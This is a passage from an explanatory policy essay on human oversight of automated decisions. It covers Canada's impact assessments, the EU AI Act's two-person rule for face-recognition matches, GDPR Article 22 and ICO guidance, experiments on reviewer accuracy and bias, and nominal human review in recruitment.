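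The government requires departments to give reasons for many of their answers, be ready to produce supporting documents, complete the assessment again before the system goes live, and publish it. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand the systems that affect clients' cases, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A lawyer who finds "likely reversible" beside a decision that ended a client's career can quote it in a complaint. Two members of the Treasury Board team behind the questionnaire told the World Privacy Forum (2024) that the assessment was a work in progress, and the team has repeatedly changed the questions and scoring.

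The government has also tightened the rules after each of the last two reviews. The 2021 text required departments to complete the assessment before using a system and to release the results, but set no deadline for doing so. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covered the timing of publication, among other issues. Since 2023, departments have had to release the results before the system goes into use.

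The fourth review dealt with compliance more directly. Under the draft, peer reviewers would examine the assessment itself as well as the system. Before the system goes live, a senior official would have to approve a summary of how it meets the directive's requirements and send that summary to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of what departments report. It has also prepared guidance to make answers to the questionnaire better and more consistent.

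These changes have some value because they make it possible to blame a named official for a false answer. They do not establish independent scoring, because the Secretariat receives the department's own summary and the draft does not require it to recalculate the score. The draft also deletes the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance, although that section referred to the government's general compliance framework, which is a separate document.

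The draft's most useful addition may be a duty to keep records. Departments would have to document complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override of the software, and use what they learn to correct problems. After a year, the passport office would know how many refusals its officials had overturned. The draft does not require the office to record how many of those corrections came too late for the applicant's journey, though that count would let it replace its guess about reversibility with a figure.

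## Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote face recognition system, whether the match could lead to an arrest or only to a photo caption. Users will not have to score the system first, as Canadian departments must do to find out whether a human has to decide.

### Searching a crowd for one face

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar that set is to another. It reports a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones.

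One-to-one verification compares a person with a single reference photograph, as when a passport gate checks that a traveller is the passport's owner. One-to-many identification compares a person with everyone in a database, as when a camera checks a passer-by against a police watchlist. Each person in the database is another chance for a false match. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* that identification needs a higher threshold to keep the overall chance of a false match the same.

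Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and *N* the number of people on the watchlist. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off a false alert is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. With an *f* of 1 in 10 million and a watchlist of 1,000 people, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

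If 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, that rate produces about 10 false alerts. If five people on the watchlist are in the crowd and the software recognises four of them, the police receive 14 alerts, of which 10, or 71 per cent, are for the wrong person. Officers who arrested everyone the system flagged would mostly arrest innocent people, even though the software ignored 99.99 per cent of the innocent passers-by.

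Some systems do better than this. According to Edakoth and colleagues, modern algorithms can miss fewer than 1 per cent of genuine matches while wrongly matching fewer than one pair in a million, although poor images and demographic differences affect their accuracy. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports in *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) that a trial in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts, or about 1 in 153,000. At this rate the station would average less than one false alert a day, but a city with ten such stations would get about 2,400 a year.

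### Which systems the rule covers

The AI Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. All high-risk systems must allow human oversight, but the two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, the first item on the list.

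The list extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. Under the preamble text in Mishcon's *Recital 17*, identification is remote if it works without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance, and compares the person with a reference database.

The European Commission has published examples on both sides of the line:

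| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Searching stadium camera footage for offenders after an incident | A camera at a stadium entrance that people step in front of to get in, even if it checks for banned fans |
| Identifying a burglar from a camera on private property | A roadside check of a driver's fingerprint against the driver's own identity card |
| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive | Unlocking a smartphone |
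| Searching the internet for photographs of a terrorist in hiding | Following a fleeing suspect by clothing and body outline |

These distinctions have little to do with how serious the consequences are. The two-person requirement covers a broadcaster that uses face recognition to find a retired minister in old footage, where a mistake might put the wrong name under a picture. It doesn't cover the stadium entrance, where a false match could keep a fan out of a game, which can't be undone later. The entrance camera also performs one-to-many identification, but it isn't remote, because the fan takes an active part.

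The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two reasons for treating remote identification as high-risk. Technical inaccuracies can lead to discrimination, and a feeling of surveillance can discourage people from speaking freely or joining a protest. A second reviewer does not address the feeling of surveillance, which can discourage people even if every match is correct.

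Providers can take a system on the list out of the high-risk class if it does only a limited task, such as preparatory work, and doesn't profile people. They assess this themselves, but must document the assessment and register the system. This exemption could conceivably help a supplier of archive software, since the draft guidelines give indexing and searching as examples of preparatory tasks. It is unlikely to help a supplier of watchlist cameras, because software that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for a decision. The provider assesses the whole system before selling it, and nobody has to assess how much a particular match could harm a particular person.

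### What the two people must do

The two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification before the deployer acts on it, and both need the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for people, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. The two people who confirm a match may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. The checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both confirmations automatically.

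The Act does not define "separately". Suppose two officers sit side by side. The first says "that's him" and clicks "confirm", and the second clicks "confirm" three seconds later. The log contains two confirmations, but the second officer may have added nothing. The better reading is that each person must reach a conclusion without knowing the other's, since otherwise the word "separately" would add little to the requirement. A police force could answer that, under the preamble, the checks should avoid delay and a log entry counts as proof. Software could easily settle the matter by hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has given theirs.

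The reviewers confirm who somebody is. Whether the identification justifies an arrest is a separate question, which national criminal procedure governs.

### When the rule applies

The European Union has postponed the two-person rule to 2 December 2027. The other duties for systems on the Annex III list apply from the same date, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

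The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A shopping centre that installs face recognition in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design will never have to follow the two-person rule, while a competitor that installs a new product in January 2028 must follow it immediately. Police forces and other public authorities get only a temporary exemption for their older systems, until 2 August 2030. If a police camera from 2027 produces a false match in 2029, the AI Act may not require a second reviewer, even in a country that doesn't use the law enforcement exception.

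### Other safeguards for police matches

Several other rules require human involvement in police matches, and most of them already apply.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the police from using live remote identification in public places except for three purposes. According to the text in Mishcon's *Article 5*, they may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also allow the use.

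Article 5(3) also requires the prior authorisation described earlier. Police who start without it in an urgent case must request it within 24 hours. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

Searches of recorded footage fall under Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out in full. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the linked personal data. They don't need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence, such as a shop's recording of a theft. This exemption is a large gap because it covers the ordinary case in which a detective has a picture of a stranger and wants a name. Even in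 these exempt searches, police may not base an adverse decision solely on the system's output.

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police data, contains a severity threshold. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

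In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that a person must individually review each match from a system that compares airline passengers' booking data with police databases and risk criteria. The matches did not involve faces, but they raised the same problem of false positives. Individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the automated check was wrong about at least five out of six people it flagged. The Court also held that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules with objective criteria, and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the computer's.

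| Rule | What it covers | Human safeguard | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Live remote identification by police in public places | Authorisation of each use; no adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification by anyone | Two people confirm each match, unless a law lifts this for policing, migration, border control or asylum | 2 December 2027 |
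| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police searches of recorded material | Authorisation of some searches; no adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated police decisions with an adverse legal or significant effect | A ban, unless a law allows them with safeguards | 6 May 2018, the deadline for national laws |

Only Article 14(5) specifies a number of reviewers. One attentive officer could satisfy the other provisions. A judge who authorises a search does not check the matches it produces.

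### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second person helps depends mainly on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer at the station with 10 false alerts a day wrongly accepts 20 per cent of them.

A single reviewer lets through 10 × 0.2 = 2 false matches a day. If a second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the two let through 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. But if the second reviewer agrees with 60 per cent of the first one's mistakes, they let through 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

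| Check before police act | False matches accepted per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3,650 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 730 |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 0.4 | 146 |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating 60 per cent of the first's mistakes | 1.2 | 438 |

The deployer pays the same wages in both cases, but the second reviewer removes 80 per cent of the remaining errors in the independent case and only 40 per cent in the other.

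Reviewers can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other, because some pairs of strangers look alike to almost everyone. Suppose that 5 of the 10 false alerts are easy and 5 are lookalikes, and that each reviewer wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the lookalikes. The average is still 20 per cent, but two reviewers working separately would both accept about 0.6 false matches a day instead of 0.4, nearly all of them lookalikes.

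A better way to make the errors independent is to have the second person check different evidence. If the first reviewer compares faces and the second finds out where the suspect was at the time, a strong resemblance won't mislead the second. If the second check wrongly confirms only 10 per cent of the remaining false matches, 0.2 get through each day. Article 14(5) doesn't specify how to verify an identification, so it allows this kind of check but doesn't require it. After a live alert, there may not be time for it before the person leaves the station.

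### How well people compare faces

The assumed error rate of 20 per cent is realistic for untrained reviewers. Edakoth and colleagues ran 2,290 good-quality photographs of 2,087 people through four commercial algorithms and picked pairs of different people whom the software rated most alike. They then asked 801 volunteers without training in face comparison to judge 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person.

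The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the loosest of three security settings and 21 per cent at the strictest. A strict threshold removes the easy cases before a human sees them, leaving the closest lookalikes. Their error rate at the strictest setting also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so an organisation's choice of software can affect how difficult its reviewers' work is.

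The strict setting is still much safer overall, so this is not a reason for the police to choose a looser one. The software errs about a hundred times as often on the loose setting. If the loose setting produced 100 false alerts, the volunteers would accept about 8.5 of them. The strict setting would produce only one, which they would accept about one time in five. However, human review becomes a weaker backstop as the software improves, because reviewers accept a larger share of the false alerts that remain.

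Real reviewers might do better or worse than these volunteers. Trained examiners would probably make fewer mistakes. But the volunteers had clear photographs and no time limit, and nobody told them that software had already declared a match. Police officers usually know about the software's match, which may incline them to agree. Three quarters of the pairs in the test showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than an officer who sees mostly genuine matches.

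The volunteers also recognised only 67 per cent of the genuine pairs, with "not sure" counted as a failure. If both reviewers had to recognise a genuine match, and their errors were independent, they would confirm 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45 per cent, of genuine matches. More than half of the wanted people whom the software had correctly found would then be let go. This figure is too high, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs that the software had rated least alike. Even so, requiring a second reviewer would mean missing some wanted people, which is the main reason a police force might give for not wanting one. The two reviewers could discuss a disagreement after answering separately, and the police could keep looking for other evidence in the meantime.

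Many police searches give the reviewer a list of candidates rather than a single match. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises three experiments on such lists. White and colleagues showed professional examiners a photograph beside the eight most similar passport pictures from a collection of more than a million, and the examiners made the correct detection roughly 70 per cent of the time. Clothier and colleagues found that newer algorithms make the task harder because they fill the list with more convincing lookalikes. Examiners become less likely to pick the right person when that person is on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when that person isn't.

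In the third experiment, Australian government examiners received lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. Edakoth and colleagues tested only single pairs, but they expect the effect of stricter settings to extend to lists.

These studies support human review but not blind trust in it. A person catches most false matches, and training probably helps. Article 14(5) requires trained reviewers but doesn't limit the length of a candidate list or set a minimum score on a face-matching test, so a deployer could comply with two people who had never measured their own error rates.

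### Wrongful arrests after false matches

Most documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition were in the United States, where the AI Act doesn't apply. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reports more than a dozen in recent years. This is probably an undercount, since suspects may never learn that the investigation began with face recognition.

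In one of the first known cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020. The software had produced a list of 243 candidates, ranked by similarity to the man in the picture. A human examiner at the Michigan State Police wrongly picked Williams, who was ninth on the list.

In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check. Osorio sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case continue, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges that the department's own policy already treated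 face recognition matches only as leads. The judge refused the detective immunity at this stage but has not yet decided whether he broke the law.

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was babysitting. Software had matched her to a bank thief, and she spent months in jail before independent records cleared her, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police in Fargo, North Dakota, face a $10 million lawsuit, apparently over the same arrest, and deny wrongdoing.

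McConvey (2026) writes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated lists of candidates as sufficient grounds for arrest. Edakoth and colleagues cite 2025 news reports that New York police wrongly arrested one man and that the London police's system mistook another for a wanted man.

A second look at the photographs probably would not have prevented all of these arrests. If Osorio closely resembled the man at the bank, a second officer might well have agreed with the first. Osorio was cleared because he had not been at the bank, and comparing faces could not have revealed that. The same goes for Lipps. A witness can also repeat the software's mistake. If police put the software's candidate into a photo lineup, the witness sees a face that the software picked from a huge collection because it looks like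 the culprit's.

Articles 5(3) and 26(10) ban decisions based solely on the system's output. This is closer to what these people needed, but it will add little if courts accept one officer's agreement that the faces look alike as sufficient corroboration.

Later review cleared both Osorio and Lipps, but Lipps had already spent months in jail. It may also be hard to find out afterwards how the police checked a match. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months unless another law requires longer, and the ruling in Osorio's case came about two years after the arrest. Police must document searches of recorded footage in the case file, but the Act doesn't require them to record how long each reviewer looked at the faces.

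### The exception for police and borders

Lawmakers can lift the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match is likely to do the most harm. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page states that police use of AI can lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. Its page on *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes the people affected as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions.

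Suppose a country uses the exception for all police work. If a shopping centre's camera wrongly identifies a customer as a known shoplifter, two people must confirm the match before a guard asks the customer to leave. But a police officer who receives a similar false alert in the square outside may arrest someone after only one colleague has checked it. The arrest could do more harm than the customer's lost afternoon of shopping, because the person arrested may lose several days, a job or the trust of their neighbours.

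Supporters of the exception make a serious argument that a second check can take too long. If a camera identifies a kidnapper on a platform two minutes before the train leaves, waiting for a second reviewer could lead to the victim's death. A small police station may have only one trained person on duty at night. Police work is also subject to safeguards that do not bind a shopping centre, including court authorisation and the Law Enforcement Directive. Police can drop the second check only if a law allows it, and courts can examine whether that law respects fundamental rights.

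These arguments justify an exception for urgent cases, but the wording of Article 14(5) allows a much wider one. It doesn't mention urgency, require a replacement safeguard or exclude arrests. A parliament could consider the second reviewer disproportionate simply because there are many matches and few staff. Most investigations of recorded footage are not urgent in this sense. The detective who suspected Osorio of check fraud did not have to act within two minutes, and a second opinion would have taken far less time than the prosecution did.

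The other safeguards only partly fill the gap. Authorisation controls which searches the police may run, and the first identification of a suspect from recorded footage doesn't need authorisation. The Law Enforcement Directive and the passenger-data judgment require human involvement, but one person can provide it. In the station example, replacing two independent reviewers with one would raise the false matches reaching the arresting officers from 0.4 to 2 a day.

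The exception allows lawmakers to remove the two-person rule where a wrong match is most serious, but doesn't require them to. Lawmakers who want to use it could keep most of the rule's benefit by limiting what the police may do after one confirmation. An officer could briefly stop somebody and ask for identification after one reviewer confirms the match, but a second reviewer would have to confirm it, preferably with other evidence, before the officer took the person to a cell. Police could then still stop the kidnapper from getting away on the train, and an innocent passenger would be delayed for ten minutes rather than held overnight.

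## What the human must do, and when

Since 2025, regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU have published guidance on which kinds of human involvement count as a human decision. Involvement can mean checking a single fact, as when a police officer confirms a face match, or weighing everything a bank knows about a customer, as when a loan officer considers an application. An employee who clicks "accept" without opening the file also formally takes part in the decision.

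### Decisions and signatures

A person makes a decision if they could have reached a different result and knew enough about the case to judge whether they should. A signature is not enough to show this, because someone can approve a result without having the power to change it or knowing much about the case.

Under the EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22, as quoted by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (Information Commissioner's Office), a reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer must also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

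A reviewer can fail one part of the test while meeting the others. A junior employee may understand a case well but need a manager's permission to overrule the software, though not to agree with it. The manager may have full authority but not know what the score measures. Either of them may see only a name and a number on the screen.

The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used will seldom find a reason to disagree with it. In the invented loan case, the employee caught the mistake by looking at the customer's actual debts.

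The rules on automated decision-making (ADM) that the UK Parliament passed in 2025 depend on whether human involvement is "meaningful". Under the draft guidance from the regulator (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the person should review the decision while they can still affect it, have the discretion to change it, understand the system's limits and risks, and take account of the data behind the result. They should do this for every person the system assesses, so spot checks are insufficient. Designing the system or entering data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions.

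The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. If the HR manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, a human has made the decision, even though the software found the problem.

According to the draft, a human sometimes makes the decision in advance. For example, a shop decides which payment cards to accept, and the software at the till only applies that rule. This reasoning is sensible for payment cards, but it could also be applied to much more serious cases. The passport program that rejected a misformatted flight date also applied a rule that somebody had set beforehand. A British office might argue that such a program made no decision, although the ICO lists the refusal of a public service among decisions with a legal effect. That argument is harder to make under Canada's directive, which expressly covers simple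 if-then rules.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, has turned the criteria into recommended working conditions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings, it recommends that at least two people check the case independently. This extends the idea behind the AI Act's two-person rule beyond biometrics, but the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment.

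### Four kinds of duty

Human duties differ in how much of the case the person has to consider and in whether they act before the effect.

| Duty | What the person does | Timing | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion without relying on the software's output | Before the effect | None of the three instruments strictly requires it |
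| Approving a recommendation | Considers the output together with the case, then accepts or changes it | Before the effect | The minimum under the GDPR if no exception applies; Canada's Levels III and IV |
| Confirming one fact | Checks a single element, such as who somebody is | Before the effect | AI Act, Article 14(5), with two people |
| Reviewing on request | Re-examines a decision that somebody contests | Usually after the effect | The GDPR's contract and consent exceptions; Canada's process for challenging decisions |

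Deciding afresh is the most demanding duty, and the closest the three instruments come to requiring it is a review after the automated decision. A customer who contests an automated refusal under Article 22(3) is entitled to a thorough assessment of all the relevant data. This is a broader examination than many applicants get from an official who routinely approves recommendations, but the customer has to ask for it and wait. For biometric matches, the AI Act requires a narrow check before anyone acts on the match.

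Lawmakers can't rank these duties by thoroughness alone. The man at the station needed an early, narrow check, while the loan applicant was better served by someone reviewing the whole file, even a week late.

The British guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026) distinguishes "human involvement", which happens during the decision, from "human intervention", which happens afterwards when the affected person asks. An organisation that provides meaningful involvement doesn't have to offer intervention, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Where intervention is required, the reviewer needs the original facts as well as the software's output, and must consider any new evidence.

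The same draft briefly mentions reversibility. Organisations must let people make representations about a decision, and how organisations do this depends partly on how far people can reverse or mitigate its effects within a certain time. An employer that rejects candidates two days before interviews might need a faster channel than one that adjusts a yearly bonus. However, reversibility affects only how people put their case after the decision, and does not require a human to act first.

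### How often a human improves the outcome

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

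The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public, whom the researchers had asked to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a small investment's proceeds to pay back. A professional who "hired" someone earned more if that person had added up many numbers correctly, and a "lender" earned whatever the borrower had chosen to repay. These payments averaged about €6 for the recruiters and €4.40 for the bankers.

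The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" program that used both. The generic program favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

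The software still changed the pattern of choices. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair program did not, and those who used the generic program discriminated against women and Italians. In a large organisation, a small influence on each choice can change many outcomes. If the advice raises a favoured applicant's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, it changes about 500 outcomes in 10,000 such choices.

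This result is more awkward than rubber-stamping because the professionals were clearly making decisions. They often departed from the advice, but they rejected good advice as readily as bad, partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Recruiters might do better in practice, since they usually have more than six characteristics to go on, can meet the candidates and have more at stake than a few euros.

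The earlier formula for the value of a review left out the harm that a reviewer can add. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer wrongly changes a correct decision, and suppose that such a mistake does as much harm as one by the software. With *p* for the software's error rate, *q* for the chance that the reviewer catches an error, *H* for the harm and *c* for the cost of a review, prior approval is worth the money only when

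(*p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *r*) × *H* > *c*.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors correct 100 decisions. If they also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors, for a net improvement of two. If they wrongly change 2 per cent, they add 196 errors, leaving 96 more than before the review.

An organisation can avoid some of this by having people review only refusals. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a refusal gives someone a benefit they shouldn't have had, which costs the organisation money but rarely does the applicant serious harm. Canada's work permit model has a similar asymmetry.

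Poland's former system for profiling jobseekers shows that a human can be present throughout and still have little influence. From 2014 to 2019, staff at Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers into a computer, according to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights. The software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and the kinds of help they could apply for.

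The profiling was rigid, according to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. The software put 2 per cent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. Job centres often treated a person's profile as a bar to particular types of assistance, and the rules made the profile difficult to change.

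Every jobseeker therefore met a human, but under the British criteria a clerk who mainly enters data is not meaningfully involved. If clerks seldom changed a profile, the rules would be at least as much the reason as any excessive trust in the software. Advisers in the Austrian system, by contrast, could correct the computed value.

An auditor cannot tell from the override rate alone how well human review works. If software gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they override 1 per cent of its decisions, and 1 per cent remain wrong. If it gets 10 per cent wrong and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, they also override 1 per cent, but 9 per cent remain wrong.

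The EDPS checklist suggests regularly slipping artificial anomalies into the work and measuring how quickly and accurately staff respond. If an office plants 50 wrong results and its reviewers find 10, they catch about 20 per cent of errors of that kind. The checklist also suggests occasionally testing staff without the software, which would show whether they can still judge a case themselves.

### How many people use later review

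The overall effect of later review depends on the share of wrongly treated people who ask for it (*a*), the share of those whose decision the reviewer corrects (*s*) and the share of the harm that a correction still repairs (*k*). Multiplied together, they give the proportion of the total harm that later review removes:

*a* × *s* × *k*.

The German committee roughly estimated that 5 per cent of people with an unfavourable credit score contest it, although people with a wrong score may well do so more often. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5 per cent of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60 per cent of those cases. Thirty people then get the right decision. If the correction repairs 80 per cent of the harm to each of them, review after the decision removes 2.4 per cent of the total harm.

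The company could still truthfully report that it reversed most of the wrongful refusals people challenged. But a high success rate may mean that many people with equally strong cases never challenged theirs. Article 22 doesn't require organisations to publish how often people challenge decisions or how often they succeed, so outsiders usually can't calculate how much the safeguard achieves.

Better information can raise the number of requests. The ICO's draft requires organisations to explain each automated decision to the person concerned, including the factors behind it, and to tell them at the same time how to challenge it. Someone who learns that the bank counted a debt twice, rather than only that their application "did not meet our criteria", has an obvious reason to object.

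The ICO recommends that organisations monitor the results of reviews, since frequent corrections may point to a fault in the system. If the same programming error affected all 30 successful complainants in the example, the company could search its records for that error and reopen the other 970 cases without waiting for requests. That would help far more people than the individual reviews did, except where the correction comes too late.

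### Whether weak review legitimises bad systems

Some critics think requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. They argue that people can't reliably perform the task the law gives them, so the human check offers false assurance. A government may accept a crude fraud-detection system it would otherwise have rejected, because an official will look at every case. When the system fails, the official takes the blame for software they did not choose and may not understand.

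Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes a similar argument about technology companies. A company can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a department of human reviewers, without ever having to seriously consider whether it should use the technology. The burden then falls on reviewers with little power, who can reduce harms but not stop them.

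If the critics are right, lawmakers should shift the burden of proof to the organisation. It could adopt a system only after showing that the software is good enough for the purpose and that its staff can actually oversee it.

Supporters of human oversight answer that poor review is a reason to improve it. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with several kinds of fairness, including non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. This is a fair objection to evidence that concerns only predictions. A clerk who predicts no better than a computer can still notice that the woman at the passport counter has a dying father and ask her to retype the date.

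Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had little support, and in follow-up interviews they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which training alone is unlikely to change. The EDPS checklist includes training on known failures and on the tendency to trust software too much. Such measures may help, but the experiment did not test them.

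The two sides largely agree about the worst systems. The EDPS examines common misconceptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), then warns in its checklist that oversight is no substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

They still differ over what an organisation may assume about its reviewers. The critics have the better case, because testing takes little effort. An office that can plant 50 errors in its reviewers' work after launch can do the same in a trial beforehand, so it has little excuse for telling a legislature that reviewers will catch mistakes if it hasn't checked whether they do. But a poor result doesn't always justify removing the human. If the office is going to use the software anyway, a reviewer who catches 20 per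 cent of the errors and adds few new ones is still better for the people affected than no reviewer.

### Adding a human to escape the threshold

An organisation can avoid Article 22 and its British replacement by involving a human in the decision, which fulfils the law's purpose if the involvement is real. But if it is nominal, the affected person is worse off than if the organisation had acknowledged that the decision was automated, because they get neither a human decision nor an offer of human review.

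British recruitment appears to work this way quite often. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*, and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. Their hiring managers looked at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected people by hand for the next stage. But the managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

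In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them. One recruitment round can therefore contain human decisions about the successful candidates and automated decisions about the others.

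This happens because reading applications properly takes so long. If 250 of 500 candidates are red, reading each application for five minutes would take about 21 hours, while glancing at each for five seconds would take about 21 minutes. The employer's records look the same either way unless they include how long the manager spent.

The ICO's findings can't show how common the practice is across the economy, because the employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them. Employers with more to hide may have declined. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

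Surveys of AI users in general are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The hiring manager in the case study could truthfully report checking outputs, having checked the green candidates carefully. The assessment also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or analytics, which helps explain why only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024.

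How tempted employers are to have a human decide in name only depends on what the law requires above the threshold. A British employer may now openly automate most rejections if it provides the safeguards. If 5 per cent of the 250 red candidates asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about three hours, much less than the 21 hours. An honest employer therefore has a practical alternative to pretending that a manager decided. An EU employer that can't rely on an exception must either spend the 21 hours or break the law. The stricter rule protects candidates better if employers follow it, but it also gives them more reason to exaggerate the manager's role.

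The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic for credit agencies, which can no longer avoid responsibility by arguing that a lender's employee made the decision, but the lender can still argue that its own employee did.

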